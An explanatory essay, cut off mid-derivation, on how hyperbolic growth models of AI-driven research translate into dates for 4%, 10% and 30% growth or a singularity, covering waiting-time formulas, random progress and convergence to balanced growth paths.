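# Does hyperbolic growth in an economic model mean very fast growth soon?

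## Growth rates, long-run paths and the question to be answered

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth in output per person at the economic frontier, usually represented by the United States, at about 2% a year since 1900. Most long-range forecasts assume that growth will continue at close to that rate. But in some growth models, if machines can do the work of researchers, growth can become *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the conditions for hyperbolic growth in an economy where AI speeds up AI research. Such a result describes the shape of the growth path, which can stay slow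 for centuries, so it does not by itself imply very fast growth within a few years.

### Four shapes of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per year, so an economy that goes from 100 to 102 in a year has grown by 2%. Formulas are simpler with the continuous rate, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's level to last year's. The two rates are nearly equal when growth is slow (2% a year is a continuous rate of 1.98%), but the gap widens as growth gets faster, and 30% a year is a continuous rate of 26.2%.

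Each row below shows one kind of growth. A step can stand for a year, a decade or a century.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| Exponential | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
| Double-exponential | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | about 4.3 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, so its growth rate falls, here from 100% to 20%. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, so its rate stays constant. In the double-exponential row, each number is the square of the one before. The number of doublings per step runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so the growth rate grows exponentially, but the level is finite at every step. The hyperbolic row is 60 divided by the number of steps left before step 5. At step 5 that number is zero, so the row has no value there.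 Economists use *superexponential* for any growth whose rate rises over time, which covers both of the last two rows.

Of the four rows, the hyperbolic one grows slowest at first. It takes four steps to catch up with the linear row, and one step later it is infinite.

A single equation generates most of these shapes:

growth rate = *a* × level^ε

The feedback exponent ε measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the level. Growth is exponential when ε is zero and linear when ε is −1. When ε is above zero, the level becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbolic row has *a* = 1/60 and ε = 1, so its instantaneous growth rate is 20% a step when the level is 12 and 50% when it is 30. A comment on the forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that the essay mostly reserves "hyperbolic" for an exponent of exactly one, although any positive exponent leads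 to a singularity. From here on, "hyperbolic" refers to any positive exponent, because that sense is the useful one for dating.

Double-exponential growth does not fit the equation, because its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, which is slower than any positive power. Ord (2026) draws attention to this gap in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Economists usually write feedback as a power, and every accelerating path in such a model reaches infinity at a finite date, so the infinity comes partly from the choice of formula. Ord gives a case where a logarithm would be natural, a population of AI researchers in which each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their total number because they learn only a little from one another.

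### Balanced growth paths and transitions

For most of the twentieth century, growth theorists had to explain why growth was so steady. Their standard answer is the *balanced growth path*, on which output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. In their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) list constant growth in output per person among the "Kaldor facts", the regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. They add that constant growth looks like a recent anomaly over longer horizons.

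Saving pulls an economy towards a balanced path. If an economy's capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) is worth three years of output and it invests 21% of output each year, investment adds 7% to the capital stock. Wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 2% a year, the same rate as output. If an invention then raises output by a tenth overnight, investing the same 21% of output adds 7.7%, and capital grows by 2.7%. As capital catches up with the higher output, its growth falls back towards 2%.

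A model's *asymptotic growth rate* is the rate it approaches as time goes to infinity, and the *transition* is the period in which the economy moves from its present rate towards that one. The two rates can differ greatly. Trammell and Korinek give the example of an economy in which machines can replace workers everywhere but land is in fixed supply and earns 5% of income. Its asymptotic rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that investment cannot expand. Before automation the only such input is labour, which earns 67% of income, and afterwards it is land. If technology improves by 1.34% a year throughout, automation raises the long-run continuously compounded rate from 2% to about 27%, which is equivalent to slightly more than 30% a year.

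That economy has no singularity, but it ends on a balanced growth path with very fast growth, so growth need not be hyperbolic to be fast. The formula also doesn't show when the economy will reach that path. People must first build the machines, and how long that takes depends on how many exist at the start. Much of the literature deliberately leaves out this transition. In an earlier version of their review, for example, Trammell and Korinek said they would cover long-run impacts rather than transition dynamics.

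### How research produces technology

Technology in these models is the output of research. The usual equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and in growth-rate form it reads:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research input (at first, the number of researchers) and δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for duplication, since two teams working at the same time often find the same thing. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. If β is one, doubling the level of technology halves the annual growth rate of technology that the same researchers can produce.

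A fixed research staff therefore delivers slower and slower growth. To keep technology growing at a constant rate, research input has to rise just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, and this gives:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *L*

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, *r*, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a value of about 0.32 for the whole US economy from earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling cumulative research raises technology by a quarter, and doubling technology takes almost nine times as much cumulative research. For technology to grow by 1.3% a year, research input must grow by about 4% a year. This agrees with the broad record over the past 80 years, when, as Davidson notes, the number of researchers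 grew exponentially while output per person grew at only a constant rate.

Returns to research effort differ between fields, and one can estimate them by dividing a field's rate of progress by the growth rate of its research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* does this for AI software and finds that the software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put *r* above one.

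As long as researchers are people, their number depends on the size of the population and on how many people society trains to do research. In Davidson's account, richer societies had more children before about 1880, larger populations produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. After the demographic transition, families had fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer produced more researchers, and growth in the frontier economies stabilized. Machines that can do research would restore this feedback from output to research, because an economy with more output can buy more of them.

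Ord shows the narrowest version of the loop in two lines. Let all research labour be AI labour, equal to the amount of computing power, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, which is *A*. Put *C* × *A* in the place of *L*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

This is the feedback equation from above with ε = λ − β. Even with no new computers, growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β, that is, if *r* exceeds one. Doubling the software doubles the research workforce, which then produces *r* further doublings. If *r* is above one, each round yields more than the round before. An inequality that separates hyperbolic from balanced growth is called an *explosion condition*.

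Growth can be hyperbolic even when returns to research are low, because output can also pay for more machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machines do all the work in production and research. Doubling the capital stock then raises output directly and improves technology through research. If the direct effect is *b* doublings of output, growth is hyperbolic when *r* + *b* exceeds one. A second copy of every factory and machine should double output, which would make *b* equal to one, but with *r* at 0.32 any *b* above 0.68 is enough. Davidson and colleagues call the two channels a technological feedback loop, which runs between fields of research, and an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances further research.

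Opinions differ on how far to trust the equation for machine researchers. It treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper replaces the single quantity with two: the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Ord also notes that the standard models describe rising efficiency and leave out intelligence, but draws the opposite conclusion. An AI that could also make itself cleverer would have more options than the model allows, so the model may give something like a lower bound. Both points are fair. The paper's objection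 matters most while AI systems still cannot do some of the work, and Ord's argument starts from a system that already does research as well as a person.

### Two kinds of explosion

"Explosive growth" has at least two mathematical meanings, which *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) distinguishes. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The double-exponential row of the table above is Type I, and the hyperbolic row is Type II.

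Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task in producing goods, and technology, *A*, improves at a steady rate *g* set outside the model. Output is then *A* times capital. With a saving rate *s*, and ignoring depreciation, output grows at a rate of *g* + *sA*, and the second term rises exponentially because *A* does. How soon growth becomes very fast depends on the starting values, as some invented numbers show. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and investment at first adds another 2%. Growth starts at 3%, reaches 5% after 70 years and 9% after 140, and takes about 270 years to pass 30% a year. If investment instead adds 26% at first, the same equation gives growth that starts at 27% and passes 30% after about 11 years.

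For Type II, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over the production of ideas. More ideas raise output, output buys capital, and capital now makes ideas with no need for people, so growth rates rise fast enough to reach infinity at a finite date. Even partial automation can suffice. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below one, the tasks left to people hold output back and there is no singularity until machines do everything. When it equals one, a large enough share of automated tasks will do. (One step in the published proof of this last result was wrong, and Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

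The result also requires that past ideas help enough with new ones. If the difficulty of making discoveries rises fast enough, the growth rate falls as technology advances, however able the researchers are. Aghion and colleagues compare researchers to fishermen and write that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas available to discover.

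Popular writing about a coming "singularity" often blurs the distinction. Aghion and colleagues read the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as predicting infinite output in finite time, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to around 2045, seems to expect only a shift to growth rates that keep rising. The two paths can look much the same over a limited number of years.

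Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that output will become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this; researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before the infinite date. Exponential models have a similar weakness. An animal population grows exponentially only until crowding slows it, but the exponential curve still describes the early years well. Physicists often treat a singularity in their equations as a sign that the model must break down and that some effect it left out takes over. In an economy, that effect might be a physical limit. Aghion and colleagues mention power plants, whose efficiency is limited by thermodynamics and has improved only modestly, while computing speed rose by a factor of about 100 billion after the Second World War. A model's *singularity date* is therefore best read as the date by which the model has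 stopped applying. Dates at which growth passes some finite rate are safer to use because they come earlier, when the model may still be right.

### How fast is transformative?

*Transformative growth* means growth far above the modern norm, and the usual threshold is 30% a year. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, in gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu require GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it rose to 95 the next year, growth that year would be 36%, but it would not count as explosive because output would still be below its earlier peak.

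The growth rate could triple and still fall well short of a threshold that high, so two lower thresholds help in interpreting the models.

| Growth per year | Continuous rate | Time to double | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.98% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 4% | 3.9% | 18 years | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

Growth of 4% would be double the frontier norm, but Davidson still includes it in the "standard story" of conventional forecasts. In the expert survey he cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. Growth of 10% would be outside that range. It is also about half-way, in proportional terms, between the 3% or so at which GWP has grown in modern times and the 30% mark. The 3% is higher than the frontier's 2% because it includes population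 growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries.

### The question

Hyperbolic growth need not be transformative in the short run, and today's 2% growth may be one point on a long superexponential trend. By Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If a hyperbola describes that history, medieval farmers lived on a hyperbolic path but could not have noticed it in their lifetimes. Whether a hyperbola fits is a separate question, and it is disputed because frontier growth has been so steady since 1900.

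Knowing that a model is hyperbolic therefore doesn't settle in what year growth, now about 2%, would pass 4%, 10% or 30%. The answer can vary widely even within one model. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on their 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that an economy only just past the explosion condition may need many decades before output diverges. They also report an illustrative calibration in which AI software research is fully automated and the singularity arrives within six years.

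## Working out dates from a hyperbolic equation

The dates implied by the feedback equation depend only on the present growth rate and the feedback exponent ε, so two hyperbolic models with different values for these can disagree by centuries.

### From growth rates to waiting times

The growth rate is *g* = *a* × level^ε. When the level rises by 1%, *g* rises by about ε%. The level rises at the rate *g*, so *g* rises at the rate ε × *g*. If growth is 2% a year and ε is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 1% of its value in a year, from 2% to about 2.02%.

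In calculus notation, d*g*/d*t* = ε*g*². The solution for *g* is a curve, but its reciprocal follows a straight line, because d(1/*g*)/d*t* = −(1/*g*²) × ε*g*² = −ε. Each year, 1/*g* falls by ε. This reciprocal is a number of years. It is 50 when growth is 2%, 25 when growth is 4%, and zero when growth is infinite. To find the wait until growth reaches some higher rate *g*₁, divide the distance that 1/*g* has to fall by the speed at which it falls:

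years until growth reaches *g*₁ = (1/*g*₀ − 1/*g*₁) / ε

years until the singularity date = 1 / (ε × *g*₀)

Here *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. The constant *a* drops out because *g*₀ already reflects it. The formula matches the hyperbolic row in the earlier table of growth shapes. That row starts at 20% a step with an exponent of one, so the formula gives 1/(1 × 0.2) = 5 steps, which is where the row became infinite.

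Now take an economy that grows at 2% a year with an exponent of 0.5.

| Growth rate | 1/*g* | Years from the start | Output (start = 1) | Output if growth stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 25 | 50 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 80 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 93 | 225 | 6.5 |
| infinite | 0 | 100 | infinite | 7.4 |

These are continuous rates. Using ordinary annual percentages adds about half a year to each reciprocal. The additions cancel when one reciprocal is subtracted from another, so the waits for 4%, 10% and 30% change by less than a month, but the singularity date moves from year 100 to year 101.

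Ord retells a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows more simply why the total wait is finite. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also double in speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the waits are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to four years. Computer speed then follows a hyperbola with an exponent of one. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the sum is still finite.

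### Why most of the path looks ordinary

The remaining wait is 1/(ε × *g*), so the growth rate doubles each time half the remaining wait passes. In the example, it reaches 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75, 16% after 87.5 and 32% after 93.75.

Growth rises slowly at first, to 2.2% after ten years and 2.7% after 25, an increase that ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide. Whatever the exponent, growth takes a fraction 1 − *g*₀/*g*₁ of the total wait to rise from *g*₀ to *g*₁. An economy that starts at 2% therefore spends half of the wait below 4%, four-fifths below 10% and 93% below 30%. A stronger feedback shortens all these periods in the same proportion.

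The calculations above assume that the growth rate rises as a power of the level. For other kinds of feedback, Ord's general method is to divide the rise in level into small steps, use the equation to work out how long each step takes, and add up the times. Two equations can be hard to tell apart even with 50 years of perfect data, yet give dates for 30% growth that are a century apart. For example, a double-exponential economy whose growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every 50 years reaches 4% in year 50, like the hyperbola above. In year 25, its growth rate is 2.8%, compared with 2.7% for the hyperbola. But it passes 10% in year 116 instead of year 80, and 30% in year 195 instead of year 93.

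### The same exponent can mean a century or two years

AI software starts from a much higher growth rate than the economy does. Researchers usually measure its progress by training efficiency, or how much less computing power is needed each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the continuous growth rate of this efficiency at about 110% a year, so it roughly triples annually. If software started at that rate and had an exponent of 0.5, its growth rate would double to 220% after 11 months, and the singularity would come 22 months after the start.

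| Exponent ε | From 2%: years until 30% growth | From 2%: years until the singularity date | From 110%: time until the singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 50 | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 93 | 100 | 22 months |
| 0.1 | 467 | 500 | 9 years |
| 0.01 | 4,667 | 5,000 | 91 years |

The same exponent gives a century in one case and less than two years in the other only because the starting rates differ by a factor of 55. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues also reaches a singularity in six years because it starts fast. They calibrate the model to trends in AI progress and automate only 5% of the work outside software.

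The starting rate for software is poorly known because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and models soon reach the top of any benchmark that could track them over many years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. With an exponent of 0.5, the singularity is 10 months away if software improves tenfold a year, about three years away if it improves twofold, and about six months away if it improves 50-fold.

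### Just past the threshold

The wait 1/(ε × *g*₀) grows without limit as the exponent ε approaches zero, so a model can satisfy its explosion condition and still imply that growth will stay near 2% for a thousand years. Ho and Whitfill add a similar caution to their own estimates. They write that the returns to research, *r*, mainly determine the long-run behaviour of AI research, and that the short run may be more complicated.

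Even an exact value of *r* would not be enough to date the singularity. In the simplest software loop, the exponent λ − β equals β × (*r* − 1). Two fields could both have an *r* of 1.4 but different values of β. If ideas quickly get harder to find in the first field and its β is 1, its exponent is 0.4. If β is 0.1 in the second, its exponent is 0.04. If both fields start at the same growth rate, the second field's singularity is ten times as far away as the first's.

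Ho and Whitfill's data show how sensitive dates are near the threshold. They estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 130% a year and its staff at about 85%. With computing power weighted at two-thirds, research input grew at about 115% a year. Dividing the 110% growth in software efficiency by this gives an *r* of about 0.96, just short of the threshold. Suppose that AI then takes over all the research, that software at first keeps improving at its old rate, and that λ is one.

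| Software improvement per year | *r* | Time until the singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.96 | never |
| 3.3 times | 1.04 | about 20 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 | about 10 months |

All three rates are well inside Epoch AI's interval, so present evidence on software progress is consistent with "never", "in a generation" and "within a year". This calculation also ignores shortages of computing power for experiments. Under one standard assumption about such a shortage, Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of *r* by two-thirds, which would rule out hyperbolic growth in every row.

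### When progress comes in jumps

Research advances in uneven steps, and the formulas above smooth them out. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out how the date changes if improvements arrive at random. In their model, each improvement, which they call an idea, multiplies AI capability by some factor. The wait for the next idea is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter, and its average length shrinks as capability rises. If every idea doubles capability and the exponent is one, the average wait halves after each idea.

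In this model, a singularity is certain if *r* exceeds one and impossible otherwise. Chance doesn't change this condition, but it gives the singularity a range of possible dates.

Li and colleagues' numerical example uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a working paper on AI systems that improve AI. These give an exponent of 0.39. The example starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is a continuous growth rate of 15.4% a month. Without randomness, the singularity is about 17 months away (1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65).

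That figure depends heavily on λ, whose value of 1.40 is above the usual maximum of one. If λ were one and *r* stayed at about 1.39, the exponent would fall to 0.28 and the wait would lengthen to 23 months.

With randomness added, the spread of dates depends on how large each idea is.

| Each idea raises capability by | Average wait (months) | Range covering 90% of cases (months) | Chance of a singularity within a year |
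|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When progress consists of many small ideas, good and bad luck average out and the smooth formula is accurate to within a month or two. When it consists of a few large breakthroughs, the date depends on when they arrive, so very early and very late dates both become more likely. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because the size of an idea in the model doesn't correspond to anything researchers have measured. Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given average wait (measured in units of the current wait for an idea), equal-sized ideas give a more predictable date than any mixture of large and small ones.

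As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks from years to months, but it doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining, even for an observer who knows every parameter. If each idea is a doubling, the average time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of cases fall between 2.1 and 7.1 times. A response that takes a year, and must be ready in time with 95% probability, therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, it is already down to 4.5 months at the outset, so even a response started then would be too late to meet that requirement.

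### When the exponent is uncertain

Uncertainty about the exponent can produce very long waits, which luck in the timing of ideas rarely does, because the exponent's true value may lie just above zero. To show this, Li and colleagues replaced the single value of *r* with a probability distribution that matches a published estimate giving *r* a 90% chance of lying between 0.727 and 2.094. Under this distribution, *r* has a 74% chance of exceeding one. They kept β and the starting rate fixed and used the smooth formula for the wait.

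If *r* exceeds one, the median wait is 17.3 months, close to the central case, with a 15% chance of a wait longer than five years and a 7.4% chance of one longer than ten. A wait of more than five years requires an *r* between 1 and about 1.11, and a wait of more than ten requires an *r* between 1 and about 1.05.

The average wait is infinite, even though every individual wait is finite. For long periods, the chance of waiting more than *t* months is roughly 8.67/*t*, so doubling the period only halves the chance. Waits of 10 to 20 years therefore add as much to the average as waits of 20 to 40 years, or of 40 to 80 years, and the sum grows without limit. An "expected singularity date" calculated from this distribution would be meaningless, but the median and the chance of passing a given year are still usable.

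These percentages apply only if *r* exceeds one. Under the same distribution, there is a 26% chance that it doesn't, in which case no singularity ever comes. The overall chance of no singularity within ten years is therefore about 31%, more than four times the 7.4% chance if *r* exceeds one.

Li and colleagues warn that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. The distribution for *r* is an assumption, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. The model is also fragile, since they show that any fixed delay before an improvement starts to help with research removes the singularity. Nor can the 17 months be added to today's date, because the calculation begins when AI does all the research, and AI was not yet doing so in August 2026. GovAI notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that month that AI systems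 were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

### Mistakes in reading the dates

The growth rate and the exponent can describe any measure of progress, but both must describe the same one. If an analyst measures the square of software efficiency instead, the growth rate doubles and the exponent halves, so ε × *g*₀ and the date stay the same. Taking the two numbers from different measures gives the wrong date. If software efficiency grows at 110% a year with an exponent of 0.39, the formula gives a singularity in 28 months. Analysts also track "effective compute", which is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power used in training. If that computing power grows at 130% a year, effective compute grows at 240%. Using 240% with the exponent for software gives 13 months, less than half the correct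 wait.

Reports that AI has made research several times faster can cause the same confusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what it would take for AI to double the pace of overall capability progress at Anthropic. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, she estimates that labour would have to become roughly 4 to 9 times as productive. Someone who took a ninefold rise in productivity to mean that capability grows nine times as fast, when it only grows twice as fast, would underestimate the time remaining by a factor of 4.5.

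The right quantity can also be hard to identify because, as Ord notes, there is no agreed measure of intelligence. A singularity date for AI software is not enough to work out when world output will grow by 30% a year, because that also depends on how much software improvements add to production.

A quoted doubling time also needs care, because the doubling time keeps changing on a hyperbolic path. Li and colleagues show that a figure of 4.5 months can lead to three different dates. They take it to mean that capability would double in 4.5 months if growth stayed at its initial rate, which puts the date 16.65 months away. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling then takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the initial rate is lower and the date is 19 months away. If someone skips the logarithm and uses 1/4.5, or 22% a month, as the growth rate, the date is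 11.5 months away.

Growth passes any given rate *g*₁ exactly 1/(ε × *g*₁) years before the singularity date. With an exponent ε of 0.5, it passes 30% a year nearly seven years before that date. With an exponent of 0.1, it passes 30% a year 33 years before and 10% a year a century before. Transformative growth can therefore begin long before a distant singularity date, and the most common misreading is to treat that date as the date when change becomes visible.

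We can use the same arithmetic to test a hyperbola long before its singularity date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of world population with a hyperbola whose exponent was one. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1960, with 66 years to go, it implied population growth of about 1.5% a year. By the halfway rule, growth should have reached 3% in 1993, then passed 10% in 2016 and 30% in 2023. Actual growth never reached 3%, so the curve had clearly failed by 1993, 33 years before its singularity date.

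## Estimating how long convergence to a balanced growth path takes

Automation can raise an economy's asymptotic growth rate without producing a singularity. An economy that falls short of the explosion condition may settle on a new balanced growth path, with growth of, say, 20% a year instead of 2%. The waiting-time formula for hyperbolas doesn't apply to it, because growth eventually levels off. The wait for 4% or 10% growth then depends on how quickly the economy approaches its new path. Depending on the model, this takes anything from a few years to several centuries. (Growth rates from here on are continuous ones.)

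### How long is the long run?

In *The Timescale of Economic Models* (1969, reprinted 1971), the economist Anthony Atkinson wrote that for many growth models, economists knew how the main variables would change but very seldom how quickly. He argued that the speed is one of a model's predictions, so checking it is another way to test the model.

In 1963, Ryuzo Sato calculated how long the capital stock would take to adjust if a government used its budget to change the national saving rate. King and Rebelo (1989) report his results in *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*. A tenth of the adjustment would take four years, half would take 30 years and nine-tenths would take a century. At that speed, an economy hit by a new shock every few decades would never get close to its balanced path.

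Atkinson's experiment used a model that had no balanced growth path, because capital's share of income drifted towards zero. The drift was so slow that the share could look almost constant over a hundred years. Stable shares of income, one of the Kaldor facts, are therefore weak evidence that an economy has reached its long-run path.

Gallo (2022), in *When is the long run?*, asked Atkinson's question about a different family of models, whose growth comes from spending that doesn't depend on current income, such as government purchases. When the growth rate of this spending rose from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, the models generally took longer to adjust than any economically meaningful period.

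### The speed of the Solow model

Sato's experiment used Robert Solow's 1956 model. In this model, people save a fixed fraction *s* of output, and population and technology grow at constant rates. In the long run, output grows at the sum of those two rates, *g*\*. A fraction *d* of the capital stock wears out each year, and α is capital's share of income.

The easiest variable to follow is the capital-output ratio, *v*, which is the number of years of output that the capital stock is worth. Investment adds *s*/*v* to each unit of capital and wear removes *d*, so capital grows at the rate *s*/*v* − *d*. Output grows at α times that rate, plus (1 − α) × *g*\*. Subtracting the growth of output from the growth of capital gives the growth rate of *v*, and multiplying by *v* gives its change per year:

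change in *v* per year = (1 − α) × [*s* − (*g*\* + *d*) × *v*]

The ratio stops changing when it equals *s*/(*g*\* + *d*). At any other value, the same fraction of the remaining gap closes every year. That fraction is the speed of convergence:

speed = (1 − capital share) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

*Speed of adjustment and other issues* (Groth 2010) uses a capital share of one third, with population growth of 1%, technology growth of 2% and depreciation of 5%. The speed of convergence is then two-thirds of the sum of these three rates (8%), or 5.3% a year. The half-life, the time in which half the gap to the balanced growth path closes, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the speed, which gives 13 years. With a capital share of three quarters, the speed falls to 2% and the half-life rises to 35 years.

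The capital share matters because of diminishing returns. When capital is scarce, each new machine adds a lot of output, some of which pays for further machines. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less, and the catch-up slows to a stop. With a higher capital share, returns diminish more slowly, so the catch-up lasts longer.

Suppose an economy with Groth's first set of values invests 24% of output, so its capital-output ratio settles at three. If it then starts to invest 32%, the ratio rises toward four, reaching 3.5 after 13 years and 3.75 after 26. Output growth jumps from 3% to 3.9%, falls to 3.4% after 13 years and eventually returns to 3%. Output is then 15% higher than it would have been had investment stayed at 24%.

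The formula also explains Sato's much longer times, because his model had no depreciation. With labour growing at 1.5%, technology at 2% and a capital share of one third, the speed is 2.3% a year and the half-life is 30 years, as he found. Adding depreciation of 5% cuts the half-life to 12 years. Another economist, Kazuo Sato, criticised the omission of depreciation in 1966. King and Rebelo add that the convergence time depends on how people save. If people always replace worn-out capital first and then save a fixed share of the remaining income, depreciation no longer speeds up convergence.

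The formula is exact for the capital-output ratio at any distance from the balanced path if the capital share is constant. It holds for other variables only near the path. Groth shows that capital per worker adjusts faster than the formula implies when it starts below its path, and more slowly when it starts above.

If technology growth itself jumps, capital catches up quickly. When technology growth rises from 2% to 20% a year in the economy that invests 24% of output, the higher long-run growth rate raises the speed of convergence to 17%, with a half-life of four years. Output growth rises from 3% to 15% at once, then covers half of the remaining distance to 21% in about eight years. In a model of this kind, then, most of the delay before fast output growth has to come before technology growth rises.

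### Estimates of the speed from data

In 1992 Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin estimated from data that economies close about 2% of the gap to their balanced paths each year. The Solow formula gives that speed only if the capital share is around three quarters, more than twice the usual figure. They suggested counting education and skills as capital, which Groth considers a reasonable way to get a share that high.

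Later studies disputed the 2% figure. Groth and Wendner (2012), in *Embodied learning by investing and speed of convergence*, put the early estimates at 1.5% to 3% a year and list higher ones of 4.7% for a sample of 75 countries, about 6%, about 7%, and 9.3% for the rich countries of the OECD. The critics argued that the early work had ignored lasting differences between countries and treated some consequences of growth as causes. The 7% estimate, by Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan, deserves extra weight here because it uses changes in the capital-output ratio, the variable for which the Solow formula is exact. The full range of estimates implies half-lives of about 7 to 46 years.

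Here, convergence means each economy approaching its own balanced growth path, and these paths can differ greatly between countries. In *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?*, Johnson and Papageorgiou (2018) looked at 50 years of growth and concluded that developing countries as a group had not closed the income gap with advanced ones. The poorer countries could still have been converging to their own paths if those paths were lower.

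King and Rebelo tested whether slow capital accumulation could explain long periods of growth, using a version of the model in which households choose how much to save. Output per person in the United States rose about sevenfold in a century. If technology accounted for a fourfold increase and the catch-up of capital for the remaining factor of 1.75, then with a capital share of one third, capital must have started at less than a fifth of its long-run level relative to technology. Its return before depreciation would have been about three times the long-run level, which implies an interest rate of about 40% a year at the start of the century, against 6.5% in the long run. If the catch-up of capital had produced the whole sevenfold rise, the rate would have started at about 800%. For Japan after the Second World War, the same method gives a rate of nearly 500% in 1950.

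Nothing in the historical record looks like this. Households in the model also respond to high returns by investing heavily, so half of the output gap closes in about six years. King and Rebelo could stretch this to 24 years by making households very reluctant to postpone consumption, but then the implausible interest rates lasted longer too. Adding costs of installing new capital instead produced implausible changes in the value of existing capital. They concluded that catching up on physical capital explains little of countries' growth.

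King and Rebelo's objection depends on diminishing returns. They note that a capital share close to one would allow a long transition with moderate interest rates, but they rule it out because capital's actual share of income is much lower. Full automation could make a share that high realistic.

### When growth waits for ideas

In models of AI research, technology growth follows the research equation from earlier:

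growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Call this growth rate *g*, and let research input *L* grow at a constant rate *n*. More research raises *g* by a proportion λ*n* each year. Harder ideas lower it by a proportion β*g*. The net effect is:

growth rate of *g* = λ*n* − β*g*

The two forces balance when *g* equals λ*n*/β, which is the asymptotic growth rate *g*\*. Substituting it for β gives:

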